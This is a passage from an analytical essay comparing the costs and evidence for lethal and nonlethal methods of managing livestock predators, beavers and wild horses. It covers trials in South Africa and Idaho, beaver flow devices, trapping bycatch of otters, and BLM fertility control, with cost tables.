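*Dead or alive?* (McManus, Dickman and colleagues, 2015) compared the cost of killing predators with the cost of keeping them away on 11 commercial livestock farms in the Eastern Cape over three years. Jackals and caracals (medium-sized wild cats) lived on all the farms, and leopards on seven. In the first year, from August 2006, the farmers kept killing predators, mostly with leg-hold traps and hired hunters. All 11 farms then stopped the killing and protected their stock in other ways. Three used guard dogs, one used alpacas, which are aggressive towards jackals and foxes, and seven put collars on all their stock.

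| Cost per head of livestock | Killing predators | First year without killing | Second year without killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | $3.30 | $3.08 | $0.43 |
| Animals lost to predators | $20.11 | $6.52 | $5.49 |
| Total | $23.41 | $9.60 | $5.92 |

The total fell by 59% in the first year without killing and by 75% in the second. Nearly all of the saving came from losing fewer livestock to predators. In the first year, protection cost only 22 cents less per head, while losses to predators fell by $13.59. The result therefore depends on whether the dogs, alpacas and collars caused that fall.

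The trial cannot show that non-lethal methods caused the drop in losses, because no farm kept killing predators for comparison. If disease had reduced the number of jackals after 2007, or wild prey had become more plentiful, losses would have fallen anyway. Farmers may also have joined the trial after an unusually bad year, in which case an ordinary year would have looked like an improvement. They reported their own losses, and McManus and colleagues accept that some may have exaggerated their first-year losses to show that they needed help.

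These errors would have to be large to reverse the result. Killing would have been cheaper in the second year of the trial only if it had held losses below $6.30 per head, less than a third of the previous year's losses. Losses fell on every farm. *Dead or alive?*, Nieusma's summary of the trial, reports that the share of stock killed by predators fell from 6–31% to 1–12% on the farms that began using collars, and from 5–45% to 0–15% on those that began using guard animals. A problem on one or two farms could not explain these drops, but a change across the whole region could.

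The accounts also make both killing and protection look cheaper than they were, because they leave out the price of traps the farmers already owned and the labour of fitting collars. Sponsors paid for the new methods on nine of the 11 farms, so most farmers tried them at little financial risk.

Thirty months after the sponsorship ended, four farms used only nonlethal methods, five combined them with killing, and two had gone back to killing alone. One of those two farmers said killing was easier because a neighbour organised it. The other hunted predators across several farms and said payment would make him more likely to use nonlethal methods. On another farm, a neighbour shot the guard dog because he feared it would harm livestock.

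An indifferent farmer who trusted these figures would have stopped using traps, because stopping saved almost $14 per head in the first year. But the five farmers who combined methods may not have made a mistake. Keeping a guard dog and also hunting for a few days might have cost even less, and McManus and colleagues did not price that combination.

### Seven years of sheep and wolves in Idaho

In 2007 a wolf pack killed sheep and guard dogs on national forest land north of Ketchum, Idaho. Officials would normally have shot some or all of the pack, but the wolves were popular with local wildlife watchers, and residents objected. Ranchers, county commissioners, government biologists and the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife agreed to try protecting the sheep without killing the wolves. Stone and colleagues, some of whom worked for Defenders of Wildlife or Wildlife Services' research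 centre, reported the results for 2008 to 2014.

For the first three years, technicians stayed from dusk to dawn with flocks grazing in the protected area. They scanned the hills with spotlights, listened for signals from radio-collared wolves, and sounded air horns and fired blanks from pistols when wolves came close. They switched between devices so that wolves would take longer to get used to them, and they steered flocks away from dens. From 2011, the shepherds did most of this themselves.

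Wolves killed 30 sheep in the protected area over seven years and 314 in neighbouring areas without the extra help. More sheep grazed in the unprotected areas, so Stone and colleagues divided the deaths by sheep-days, where one sheep-day is one sheep grazing for one day. They estimated that wolves killed sheep in the unprotected areas at about 3.5 times the rate in the protected area. No rancher or official killed a wolf in the protected area during those years.

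The areas were not assigned at random, and some of the accounting favours the project. If wolves killed sheep in the protected area before July or after 15 October, the researchers counted the deaths as unprotected ones. Most flocks on both sides of the comparison already had a shepherd and guard dogs, so it tests only the extra night work.

Killing wolves also appears to have helped ranchers, at least briefly. In 2014 government staff removed two packs from the unprotected area, and wolves killed only one sheep there that year, compared with five in the protected area. Stone and colleagues suggest that the killing may have kept losses down until new wolves moved in. In the northern Rockies, repeat attacks usually come from a new pack that has taken over the territory within two years.

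The ranchers' strongest argument is that the project cost more than the sheep it saved from wolves were worth. Its own budget shows that it spent $20,250 in 2014 on a seasonal technician and equipment, about $1 for each sheep in the protected area. If the protected flocks had lost sheep at the unprotected rate, wolves would have killed roughly 13 more a year. Saving each of those sheep therefore cost well over $1,000, many times what a sheep is worth. The guards may have prevented other losses too, since they also chased off coyotes, which kill far more sheep than wolves do in that region.

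Predators killed 13.6% of the livestock on the South African farms in the year of lethal control, while wolves killed about 0.3% of the sheep in the unprotected part of Idaho over a 100-day season. A method that prevents two thirds of losses therefore saves a lot of money on the South African farms and very little in Idaho. In Idaho the main beneficiaries were the wolves and the people who liked having them there. Some of those people helped pay for the method despite the small savings, through conservation groups, private donations and the county government.

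### How strong the evidence is

Ranchers and conservationists both tend to overstate what researchers know about protecting livestock from predators. Treves, Krofel and McManus found only 12 tests in North America and Europe that could support a firm conclusion. They accepted tests that randomly assigned farms to a method or a comparison group, which is the best design, and tests without random assignment that compared changes in losses between treated and untreated places or periods.

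| Type of method | Tests | Losses or intrusions fell | No clear change | Losses rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlethal | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Lethal | 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

These results favour nonlethal methods, but they come from only 12 tests. If we assigned the six successes to tests at random, nonlethal methods would get at least four about one time in eight. The successes also differ in size. In one study of lynx and sheep, killing a male lynx saved 13 lambs and killing a female saved two. Because a lynx roams across many flocks, the average farmer saved less than one lamb for each lynx killed.

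None of the seven lethal tests used random assignment, and only two of the nonlethal tests did. One found that fladry worked on wolves but not on coyotes. The other tested guard dogs on farms where predators killed no livestock in either group, so it could show only that the dogs kept predators out of the pastures.

In *Carnivore conservation needs evidence-based livestock protection* (2018), Van Eeden, Eklund and colleagues combined this review with three others. Together, the four had screened more than 27,000 candidate studies and kept 114, few of which supported strong conclusions. Guard animals, enclosures and fladry repeatedly did well. Treves, Krofel and McManus were among the paper's authors, so it is not an independent check on their earlier work, but it does correct the 2016 review by noting that one of its tests had since proved too weak to count.

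Newer trials swap the conditions halfway through, so each herd experiences both the method and the comparison. Treves, Fergus and colleagues (2024) describe several in *Gold-standard experiments to deter predators from attacking farm animals*. In the Chilean highlands, researchers tested Foxlights on 11 herds of alpacas and llamas. The lights deterred pumas but may have attracted Andean foxes. At a second Chilean site, with more people and more pumas, the same lights did not appear to deter pumas. The highland pumas had probably seen few artificial lights before, which would explain the difference.

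A larger trial in Colombia, with 25 to 32 herds, did not show that lights kept jaguars and pumas away, yet the farmers thought better of nonlethal methods by the end. Their approval is therefore poor evidence that a method works, and the same caution applies to ranchers' confidence in shooting coyotes.

Louchouarn and Treves (2023), in *Low-stress livestock handling protects cattle in a five-predator habitat*, tested range riders in Alberta. The ranchers refused to leave any herd without a rider, so the trial compared one experienced rider with the same rider plus one or two novices. Predators killed only one cow, between the two conditions, so the trial provides no evidence that the extra riders saved cattle. The case for having a rider at all depends on a comparison with attacks on the same pastures in earlier years.

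The evidence that killing predators protects livestock is even thinner. In 2024, Treves and colleagues knew of only one reliable randomised trial of a lethal method, in which Australian researchers poisoned foxes and found no significant effect on lamb losses. That result might not apply to coyotes or wolves, since foxes are not native to Australia. In *Killing wolves to prevent predation on livestock*, Santiago-Avila, Cornman and Treves (2018) concluded that killing wolves may protect one farm but harm its neighbours. A rancher may therefore see fewer attacks on his own land after a wolf is killed, even if losses across the district have not fallen.

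### Set-up, upkeep and flock size

Most nonlethal methods cost more to start than to continue. McManus and colleagues used these prices:

| Method | Purchase | Upkeep per year |
|---|---|---|
| Guard dog | $553 | $432 |
| Alpaca | $860 | $98 |
| Collar, for each sheep | $3.50 | $0.35 from the second year |

The cost of killing predators is steadier from year to year. Farmers who use traps have to pay someone to check them every day, and hunters in the trial charged $79 a day plus $122 for each jackal or caracal they shot. In the first year the two approaches cost almost the same, so a farmer who expects to sell up within a year would save little by choosing nonlethal protection. If upkeep had stayed at its second-year level, nonlethal protection would have averaged $0.96 per head over five years, compared with $3.30 for killing.

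The cheapest method depends on the size of the flock. A dog costs the same whether it guards 100 sheep or 1,000, while each additional sheep needs its own collar. Over five years a dog costs $2,713 and a collar $4.90, so a dog is cheaper once the flock exceeds about 550 sheep. If the flock needs three dogs, it must exceed about 1,700 sheep before dogs are cheaper. A technician also costs less per sheep in a larger flock. The Idaho project cost about $1 per sheep with 20,000 sheep, but the same technician would cost about $10 per sheep with 2,000.

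The cost of fencing also depends on the land. The South African farms averaged 4,291 hectares and about 1,500 animals. A fence around a square farm of that size would be 26 kilometres long, or about 17 metres per animal. On better pasture that supported ten animals per hectare, the same flock would need just over 3 metres per animal. For a flock of a given size, the length of fence doubles if the number of animals per hectare falls to a quarter. Dry country supports fewer animals per hectare, so it is expensive to fence, and steep or forested ground is harder to fence. The Idaho flocks walked more than 200 kilometres in a season, so the project put fladry only around the places where they slept.

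Habituation also makes protection more expensive. A device that works for four months instead of forty costs ten times as much per month of protection. Khorozyan and Waltert looked for studies that tracked a method's effect over time and found 26 usable cases. Electric fences prevented all losses in several of them, for three months to three years. So did calving control, in which ranchers concentrate births into a short season so that predators have less time to take the young. Sounds and lights began to fail after three to five months, and guard animals after one to five.

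The figures for guard animals are less reliable than they look. In the study of llamas, losses also fell in the flocks without llamas, which made the llamas seem less useful over time. A method that loses its effect after four months may still be worth buying for a two-month lambing season. Killing coyotes also loses its effect, because they often respond to moderate killing by having more surviving young.

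Newer devices are designed to be less predictable, so that predators take longer to get used to them. Blink+A, developed in Chile by Nicolás Lagos of the wild cat charity Panthera and the researcher Javiera de la Fuente, combines flashing lights, adjustable sounds and a network connection, according to Rewildology's *Illuminating Coexistence* (2025). Panthera's *Blink+A* describes electronic deterrents as generally cheaper and easier to use than other methods, but the lower price helps only if predators keep avoiding the device. The results with Foxlights are a reason to test Blink+A at several sites and for more than one season. Such a device would help ranchers most if it replaced night guards, because wages make protection expensive on open land.

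### Why ranchers still choose killing

The most practical objection to non-lethal methods is the labour they require. More than 85% of the Idaho project's spending went on technicians and their transport. Somebody had to stay awake near the sheep, in mountains with few roads, and know which device to use and when. Stone and colleagues call the need for an experienced person on site a major limitation. A trap needs only one visit a day, and a rancher who calls a government hunter may have no extra work.

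The first payment is another obstacle, even if it is much smaller than the eventual saving. All 11 South African farmers said they would pay for nonlethal methods that worked, but only two paid from the start. A grant doesn't always solve this. *Use of European Funds and Ex Post Evaluation of Prevention Measures*, a study of wolf damage in northern Italy, reports that many farmers turn down money for fences, partly because the permits are complicated. It adds that livestock may be less productive in confined spaces, a cost not included in the price of a fence.

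Public spending can also make killing predators cheaper for ranchers than deterring them. When Stone and colleagues wrote, Idaho's ranchers had government help with killing but no permanent programme to help with nonlethal deterrents, so a rancher there paid about a dollar per sheep for deterrents and almost nothing for killing. Oregon and Washington have changed that choice by offering technical help with nonlethal methods and by requiring ranchers, in some circumstances, to try reasonable ones.

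Many ranchers also doubt that the methods work. Some experienced wolf researchers wrote in 2003 that protecting livestock across large areas was mostly ineffective and expensive, and a rancher who tries flags and loses a dozen sheep in one night has good reason to doubt them. Some of these failures happen because the methods are set up badly. One farmer played loud music in his barn for weeks to scare predators, but he had left a dead horse beside it, and the smell of a carcass can attract wolves from miles away. In the Idaho project, all but one of the operators resisted changes at first. After three years, ranchers and county commissioners asked for the project to continue over a larger area, which suggests that seeing the methods used properly persuaded some of them.

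Some farmers want to kill predators for reasons other than protecting their livestock. McManus and colleagues note that hunting can bring prestige and enjoyment, which a cheaper fence may not outweigh. Habit has a similar effect. Ranchers in Patagonia also have a financial motive, since they estimate that they lose $100 for every sheep a puma kills. But at the ranch with 20 guard dogs, a conservation worker had persuaded only two of the gauchos to come and watch pumas with her, according to the Sierra Club.

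Money and feeling also shape American policy on wolves. Wolves gained federal protection under the Endangered Species Act in 1974, and the government reintroduced them to Idaho in 1995 and 1996. Since then, people have killed more than 2,400 wolves across the northern Rockies in response to reported attacks on just over 6,000 sheep and cattle, or about one wolf for every two or three animals lost. President Trump has argued that ending federal protection would help ranchers. Bolster and Aldhous (2026) report in *Trump Targets Big Bad Wolves* that ranchers support the change even though wolves kill few cattle, and that Trump's decision to lift tariffs on foreign beef is costing them money.

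## Beaver dams and devices that control flooding

Beavers come into conflict with people mainly by damming streams and plugging culverts, the pipes that carry water under roads, which floods roads, crops and septic systems. People usually respond by killing the beavers and tearing out the dam. They can instead install a flow device, a pipe or fence that keeps the water at a safe level while the beavers stay. Where beavers keep returning to the same place, a device usually costs less than repeated trapping, so a road department should choose one even if it doesn't care about beavers. Wildlife Services installs flow devices, but it also killed 23,421 beavers in fiscal 2025, according to the Center for Biological Diversity.

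### How a flow device works

Beavers need a pond deep enough to cover the entrance to their lodge. They find leaks in a dam by the sound and feel of running water and plug them quickly. If a road crew cuts a notch in the dam, the beavers may close it overnight.

A pond leveller is a wide plastic pipe that runs through the dam. Its upstream end lies underwater in a wire cage, well out in the pond. When the pond rises above the pipe's highest point, the extra water drains away, so the installer sets the water level by setting the pipe's height. The Miistakis Institute's *Flow Device Cost Analysis* (2023) compares this to an overflow valve. Beavers are less likely to notice water entering the pipe that far from the dam, and the cage stops them from blocking the intake. The pond must stay deep enough for the beavers, or they may build another dam nearby.

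A culvert protector is a fence around the mouth of a culvert. A beaver can plug a bare culvert with a few armfuls of mud and sticks, but it has to dam the whole length of the fence to block a fenced one. Installers often combine a fence with a pipe. Someone has to clear debris from both from time to time.

### Why trappers have to come back

Trapping removes the beavers but leaves the stream that attracted them. Young beavers leave their parents at about two years old to look for somewhere to live, and a vacant site with food and the remains of a dam suits them.

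In Wisconsin, beavers soon return to streams that have been cleared. Wildlife Services removes beavers and dams from selected trout streams, most of them every year. By autumn, these streams have about 40% as many colonies as untreated ones, according to an environmental assessment by USDA Wildlife Services (2026). The NC Wildlife Resources Commission's *Beaver Damage Management in North Carolina* reports that a state programme run by the same agency kills less than 0.5% of the state's roughly one million beavers each year. The programme aims to solve particular problems, not to reduce the population, so many beavers remain to move into cleared sites.

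### Roads in Virginia and ponds in Alberta

Boyles and Savitzky (2008), in *An Analysis of the Efficacy and Comparative Costs of Using Flow Devices*, tested the devices on roads in Virginia's coastal plain. Between June 2004 and March 2006 they installed 40 devices at 21 sites that transport staff had identified as chronic problems. In August 2007 the staff said that 39 of the 40 were working properly.

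At 14 sites with cost records, the transport department had spent more than $300,000 on road repairs, preventive maintenance and beaver control. Installing the devices there cost about $44,500, or $3,200 a site. Upkeep came to about $20 a site per year, but that figure is probably too low because the devices were new. The sites were also among the worst in the area, so some might have improved anyway, and the study had no similar sites without devices for comparison. But the saving was so large that the devices would still have saved money even if the estimates were off by a fair amount.

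Hood, Manaloor and Dzioba (2018) followed devices for longer in *Mitigating Infrastructure Loss from Beaver Flooding*. They installed 12 pond levellers in a protected area near Edmonton, Alberta, and compared the cost of the devices with the costs they avoided. After discounting later years, they estimated a net saving of C$81,519 over three years and C$179,440 over seven, or about C$15,000 a site over the seven years. One device needed regular maintenance until the researchers redesigned it. A road crew with hundreds of culverts might not have done that work, so the results show what the devices can do when they are closely looked after.

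### One site over ten years

Whether a device saves money depends mostly on how often beavers come back. Suppose beavers have just blocked a culvert. Each round of trapping and dam removal costs an assumed $2,000, based on the $1,338,475 that North Carolina's transport department paid for 677 beaver projects in the year to June 2025. Each return also does an assumed $1,000 of damage to the road before anyone notices. The device costs $5,000, roughly the Virginia price after inflation, plus $300 a year to maintain, or $8,000 over ten years.

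The department traps once at the start. If r is the chance that beavers return in any later year, it can expect to trap 1 + 9r times in all. Each time costs $3,000, including repairs.

| Beavers return | Expected rounds of trapping | Trapping alone | Trapping and road repair | Device and upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 10 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $8,000 |
| Every second year | 5.5 | $11,000 | $16,500 | $8,000 |
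| Every third year | 4 | $8,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| Every fifth year | 2.8 | $5,600 | $8,400 | $8,000 |
| Every tenth year | 1.9 | $3,800 | $5,700 | $8,000 |

Trapping becomes cheaper when r falls below about 0.19, meaning that beavers return less than once every five and a half years. If the beavers never damage the road, trapping is cheaper when they return less than once every three years. Discounting later spending at 5% a year moves the first threshold only slightly, to about once every five years, and so does assuming that one device in eight fails at the start.

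North Carolina's road projects killed an average of 2.3 beavers each. At a site where beavers return every year, ten years of trapping would kill about 23 beavers and cost $22,000 more than the device. An agent that had done this calculation would install the device even if it were indifferent to beavers. At a site where they return every tenth year, the device costs $2,300 more than trapping and saves about four beavers. A department would choose it there only if it valued sparing each beaver at more than roughly $530.

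The calculation is very different for a private landowner, who is subsidised like the rancher. In the counties that take part in North Carolina's programme, landowners pay $25 a visit and $150 for each large dam removed. A typical problem takes ten visits, so with one dam the landowner pays $400, while the programme spends an average of about $2,400 on each project. Even if the beavers came back every year, the landowner would pay $4,000 over ten years, half the price of the device. Only flood damage to the landowner's own property could make the device the better buy.

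The NC Wildlife Resources Commission estimates that each dollar spent on the programme prevents $5.30 of damage. Like the sheep industry's figures, this estimate is relative to doing nothing. The programme's annual accounts cover trapping and dam removal but no flow devices.

### Where devices do not work

A flow device is useful only if people can tolerate a pond. On very flat land, a pond deep enough for beavers may still flood a field or a septic system. The device's pipe carries too little water to prevent flooding in a large storm, and it soon clogs in streams that carry a lot of silt and branches. In a drainage ditch with many small dams, each dam might need its own pipe. Flow devices also don't stop beavers from felling valuable trees or digging into an earth bank.

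Trout streams are the largest exception in Wisconsin, because the state wants cold, free-flowing water there and any dam obstructs it. Wildlife Services kills an average of 1,330 beavers a year to keep these streams clear, about 42% of the beavers it kills in the state. USDA APHIS is therefore right that nonlethal methods cannot resolve every conflict. Wildlife Services kills the other 58%, more than 1,800 a year, because of blocked culverts, flooded roads and similar problems. Devices would suit some of those sites, but the published figures don't show how many.

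The number of beavers that Wildlife Services kills nationwide has hardly changed. It was 24,543 in 2019, according to Martinez Beavers' *Beavers Are Number Two in the Killing Fields*, and nearly 25,000 in 2021, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Data shows that a federal agency killed thousands of wild animals* (2022). The agency's small budget for nonlethal methods has to cover beavers as well as livestock, according to NPR's *data sentences*.

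### Otters in beaver traps

Wildlife Services catches about three quarters of its Wisconsin beavers in body-grip traps, metal frames that snap shut on whatever swims through. Otters use the same channels and are close enough in size to beavers to set off the traps. Between fiscal 2020 and 2024, the agency's beaver work in Wisconsin captured 15,941 beavers and killed 1,784 other animals, about one for every nine beavers. It killed 701 river otters and freed only 13.

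The agency unintentionally killed 518 river otters nationwide in fiscal 2025, according to the Center for Biological Diversity. The Center did not break that figure down by trap, but most of the otters probably died in beaver traps. At Wisconsin's rate of one otter for every 22 beavers, staff nationwide would have caught more than 1,000 otters. The national rate must be lower, but beaver trapping could still account for nearly all 518 deaths. In 2023, Wisconsin's beaver work alone killed 152 of the 658 otters that the agency killed by accident nationwide.

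The agency has tried to avoid killing otters. In 2015 and 2016, Willging and colleagues tested body-grip traps in Wisconsin with the trigger moved to one side so that otters might slip past. The USDA Wildlife Services assessment describes the change as ineffective. Foothold traps catch fewer otters, one for every 64 beavers, compared with one for every 18 in body-grip traps. But they also endanger animals that walk along the bank, and trappers set them so that the captured beaver drowns. A working flow device makes both kinds of trap unnecessary.

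Fur trappers can avoid ponds where they see signs of otters. Wildlife Services has to work wherever the flooding is, and it usually tries to catch every beaver there, so it may set more traps and leave them in place longer.

### Massachusetts makes trapping harder

In November 1996, Massachusetts voters banned most use of foothold and body-grip traps. Trappers could still use cage traps, but these are bulky, expensive and slow to set. The ban therefore made killing a beaver harder and more expensive, but still legal. In the model, this should make even people who don't care about beavers more likely to use flow devices.

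In 1998 Michael Callahan founded a company that installs flow devices in the state, and in 2005 he reported results from several hundred conflict sites. About 3% of the culvert fences and 13% of the pond pipes had failed. Where people relied on trapping, beavers had resettled most of the sites, usually within two years. Callahan sells the devices, so the failure rates he reported need independent checking, but the rapid resettlement fits the evidence from Wisconsin.

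After the ban, the catch by licensed trappers fell sharply, and the state's estimate of its beaver population rose from about 24,000 in 1996 to about 70,000 a few years later. That estimate is rough, but complaints about flooding rose too. In 2000 the legislature let local boards of health issue ten-day permits for the banned traps where beavers threatened health or safety, such as by flooding a road or a well.

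People killed fewer beavers for fur, but it is unclear whether they killed fewer because of flooding. Counts of licensed catches leave out many of the beavers that towns and landowners kill, and a larger population means more blocked culverts. Killings because of flooding may therefore have risen, even if people killed the beavers in a smaller share of flooding cases. The ban probably encouraged the use of flow devices, but lawmakers relaxed it once flooding made the protection that voters wanted for beavers more burdensome.

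Restricting one agency would probably achieve much less than the Massachusetts ban, which applied to every trapper, so people could not avoid it by changing contractors. USDA Wildlife Services considered what would happen if it stopped killing beavers in Wisconsin except on trout streams. It expects that most clients would hire other trappers or use their own staff, and that the long-term change in beaver deaths would be minimal. The agency has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is plausible, because clients already pay about 98% of the cost of its beaver work there and could spend the money elsewhere. The new trappers would not have to report how many beavers they killed.

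### Why the cheaper method spreads slowly

The person who buys a device often doesn't receive the savings. In the Alberta study that the Miistakis Institute cites, municipal beaver control cost $21,933, while maintenance and damage repair cost $108,615. If one office pays for beaver control and another repairs the roads, most of the savings go to the second office. The first office sees only that a $5,000 device costs more than a $2,000 visit from a trapper.

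The costs and benefits also extend to neighbours. A pond that one landowner tolerates may flood the next property, and its young beavers will eventually look for streams of their own. North Carolina's programme counted 675 adjacent landholders who benefited from its work without paying. A full comparison would include the cost of any flooding that a device fails to prevent on neighbouring land and the value of the wetland it preserves.

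Skilled installers are also scarce. An installer has to judge the stream's flow, the depth the beavers need and where they might build next. A whole road department can conclude from one badly placed pipe that devices don't work. Trappers are easier to find because fur trapping and government programmes have trained them for generations. North Carolina offers landowners free training in both lethal and nonlethal methods, but few show interest in doing the work themselves, probably because they lack the time or the ability.

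Annual budgets add to the problem. If beavers return every year, the device in the example costs $5,300 in the first year, compared with $3,000 for trapping and repairs. After two years the device is cheaper, with a total cost of $5,600 compared with $6,000. But a manager who has only $3,000 to spend each year can't afford the device, so he will trap this year and again when the beavers return.

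## Wild horses on American public land

The Bureau of Land Management, which allows Wildlife Services to set cyanide devices on its land, also manages wild horses and burros (donkeys) in ten western states. The bureau's *BLM Seeks Initial Input on Analysis of Wild Horse and Burro Management* estimates that the herds are more than three times larger than the land can support. Killing the surplus would be the cheapest way to reduce the herds, but Congress won't pay for it and many voters would be outraged. So the bureau catches horses with helicopters and, if nobody takes them, feeds them until they die. A contraceptive vaccine could save much of that money, but the bureau gave only 921 fertility treatments in fiscal 2025.

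### The ban on killing healthy horses

In the 1950s and 1960s, hunters chased wild horses with trucks and aircraft and sold them for pet food. Velma Johnston, a secretary from Nevada, campaigned against the trade, and schoolchildren across the country wrote to Congress. In 1971 both houses passed the Wild Free-Roaming Horses and Burros Act unanimously. The Act made it a crime for private citizens to capture, harass or kill the animals on public land.

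The Act lets the government itself kill wild horses. Since a 1978 amendment, the bureau has had to remove surplus horses by first killing old, sick and lame animals, then offering healthy ones for adoption, and finally destroying those nobody wants "in the most humane and cost efficient manner possible". The Bureau of Land Management's *Program Data* explains that a 2004 amendment also requires it to sell, without conditions, animals that are over ten years old or that adopters have passed over at least three times.

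A clause in the yearly spending laws protects healthy horses from being killed. The bureau decided on its own to stop killing them in 1982. Congress then barred it from spending money on such killing from fiscal 1988 to 2004, and has done so again every year since 2010. Each clause expires with its spending law, so if Congress left it out one year, the 1978 instruction to destroy unwanted horses would apply again.

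The ban still held in early December 2026. President Trump's budget proposals for fiscal 2026 and 2027 both omitted the clause, but Congress put it into the 2026 law, according to Roll Call's *Congress looks to stop horsing around on wild mustangs and burros* (2026). For 2027, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 9171* (2026) would again deny money for "the destruction of any healthy, unadopted, and wild horse or burro" and for sales that lead to slaughter. Congress had not passed that bill when the fiscal year began in October, so the government has since run on a stopgap law, which appears to last until 11 December, based on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026). Stopgap laws normally carry over the previous year's conditions.

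Public outcry has twice made the bureau back away from killing wild horses. In 2008 the bureau said it might have to kill horses because it could not afford to keep them. In 2016 its advisory board recommended killing the tens of thousands of horses in holding or selling them without conditions.

Some horses reach the slaughterhouse anyway. The bureau sold 1,509 animals in fiscal 2024 and 3,718 in 2025. A New York Times investigation described by Roll Call linked at least dozens of the animals sold in 2025 to auctions that supply slaughterhouses. The bureau now makes buyers certify that they will not knowingly or carelessly pass an animal to anyone who might turn it into a commercial product, according to Western Livestock Journal's *BLM invests in fertility control for wild horses* (2026). But the bureau can lose track of a horse that changes owners several times.

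Americans care less about other horses than about wild ones. Joanna Grossman of the Animal Welfare Institute told Roll Call that about 166,000 American horses went to Mexico and Canada for slaughter in 2012. Wild horses are much safer because many Americans see them as a symbol of the frontier, not because they suffer more than other horses.

### Horses on the range and in holding

The bureau estimated that 61,523 horses and 23,943 burros lived on its land on 1 March 2026, or 85,466 animals in all. Its maximum target is 25,592. Another 58,025 were living in its corrals and pastures in May.

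| Fiscal year | Animals removed | Fertility treatments | Spending on holding | Spending on round-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 13,666 | 1,160 | $72.4 million | $4.6 million |
| 2022 | 20,193 | 1,622 | $83.4 million | $12.2 million |
| 2023 | 5,335 | 720 | $108.5 million | $5.0 million |
| 2024 | 16,140 | 1,038 | $101 million | $8 million |
| 2025 | 7,853 | 921 | – | – |

The bureau spent $153 million on the programme in 2024, 66% of it on holding and 5% on round-ups. It does not list fertility control separately, but that spending is presumably part of the $28 million for monitoring and other activities. Spending on holding more than doubled between 2012 and 2024, from $43 million. The bureau gave 1,045 fertility treatments in 2012 and 1,038 in 2024, and the yearly number ranged from 384 to 1,622 in between.

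The removals have not reduced the herds for long, because a herd can double about every four years. Over the five years in the table, the bureau removed more than 63,000 animals. The 2026 population was still within 723 animals of the estimate five years earlier, according to Return to Freedom's *BLM wild horse and burro population estimate climbs; 14,378 to be captured*. The group campaigns against removals, but the bureau's figures support this comparison.

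### How fertility control works

The bureau most often uses a vaccine called PZP, short for porcine zona pellucida, the protein coat around a pig's egg. A vaccinated mare's immune system makes antibodies against the pig protein. The antibodies also stick to the coat around her own eggs and stop sperm from attaching. She still comes into season, but she rarely conceives.

Liquid PZP requires two initial doses and then a yearly booster. PZP-22 combines a dose with slow-release pellets and is meant to last about 22 months, though its effect often weakens in the second year. Darters can deliver the liquid from a distance, but staff usually catch the mare and inject the pellets by hand.

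GonaCon, a vaccine that Wildlife Services scientists developed, causes antibodies to block GnRH, a hormone needed for ovulation. The mare then stops producing eggs. A single dose prevents only some pregnancies, but a second can prevent most for several years. Staff can also fit a captured mare with an intrauterine device, which works while it stays in place, though the bureau fitted only 49 between 2021 and 2025. The bureau has begun testing another vaccine, Oocyte Growth Factor, and researchers hope one dose will last three years or longer, according to All Ag News' *BLM's Fertility Vaccine May Control Wild Horse Population*.

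Fertility control does some harm. Injections can cause abscesses, and mares given the vaccine PZP keep coming into season, so stallions may go on pestering them. But the mares avoid the strain of pregnancy and nursing, and many of them live longer as a result.

Wildlife managers also use PZP on elephants in South African reserves and on deer in parts of the United States. Pigeons can take a contraceptive in food, and companies sell a bait that reduces fertility in rats. Vaccines delivered by dart work best in small, enclosed populations where staff can recognise individual animals. On Assateague Island in Maryland, the National Park Service began controlling a herd's fertility in 1994, and the herd has since shrunk to about half its peak size. It had 83 horses in March 2026, within the target of 80 to 100, according to the National Park Service's *2026 annual horse population update for Assateague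 Island National Seashore* (2026).

Stopping a herd's growth with a fertility vaccine requires treating most of the mares. A herd of 1,000 horses might have 400 mares of breeding age, which produce 230 foals a year. If 50 horses die each year, the herd grows by 180, or 18%. A vaccine that works in 90% of treated mares prevents 0.9 × 230/400, or about 0.52, foals per treated mare each year. Preventing 180 births therefore requires keeping 348 mares, or 87% of them, on the vaccine. In a slower-growing herd with 220 births and 70 deaths, the share is 76%.

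### What ten years would cost

In 2013 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reported in *Using Science to Improve the BLM Wild Horse and Burro Program* that most herds were probably growing by 15–20% a year and that the bureau was undercounting its horses. It also found that round-ups help keep growth high, because removing some horses leaves more food for the rest. Without intervention, lack of food and water would eventually limit the herds, and many horses would starve. The committee named PZP, GonaCon and chemical vasectomy of stallions among the most promising alternatives, and warned that continuing as before would be "expensive and unproductive".

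Economic models suggest that fertility control saves money, but they disagree about how much. Bartholow (2007), in *Economic Benefit of Fertility Control in Wild Horse Populations*, projected costs for four herds over 20 years. Adding a two-year contraceptive to the usual round-ups cut variable operating costs by about 15%, or by about 30% if the proportion of males was also raised. The bureau still needed holding facilities in every scenario. De Seve and Boyles Griffin (2013), in *An Economic Model Demonstrating the Long-Term Cost Benefits of Incorporating Fertility Control*, estimated that fertility control would save about $8 million over 12 years in a single management area. Boyles Griffin worked for the Humane Society of the United States, which promotes the contraceptive PZP, so Bartholow's estimate is safer to rely on.

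Suppose the herd of 1,000 is already at its target size, so the bureau has to remove or prevent the birth of 180 horses a year. Catching a horse costs an assumed $600, slightly above the bureau's recent average. About 60% of the animals removed since 2021 have found private homes, at a cost of roughly $2,400 each. Lifetime care for each of the others costs about $15,000, according to the Bureau of Land Management's *BLM awards $25 million to accelerate wild horse and burro training*. The average cost per horse removed is therefore $600 + 0.6 × $2,400 + 0.4 × $15,000, or $8,040.

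The price of a fertility treatment is less certain. American Wild Horse Conservation's *Federal Wild Horse and Burro Advisory Board Tells Bureau of Land Management* reports that the bureau's advisory board questioned a plan to spend $5 million on 1,200 treatments, or about $4,170 each. The table uses that price and assumes that killing and burying a captured horse costs $100.

| Method | Mares on the vaccine | Horses removed each year | Ten-year cost, one-year dose | Ten-year cost, three-year dose |
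|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch and kill | 0 | 180 | $1.3 million | $1.3 million |
| Catch, then rehome or hold | 0 | 180 | $14.5 million | $14.5 million |
| Vaccinate half the mares and remove the remaining surplus | 200 | about 77 | $14.5 million | $8.9 million |
| Vaccinate 87% of the mares | 348 | 0 | $14.5 million | $4.8 million |

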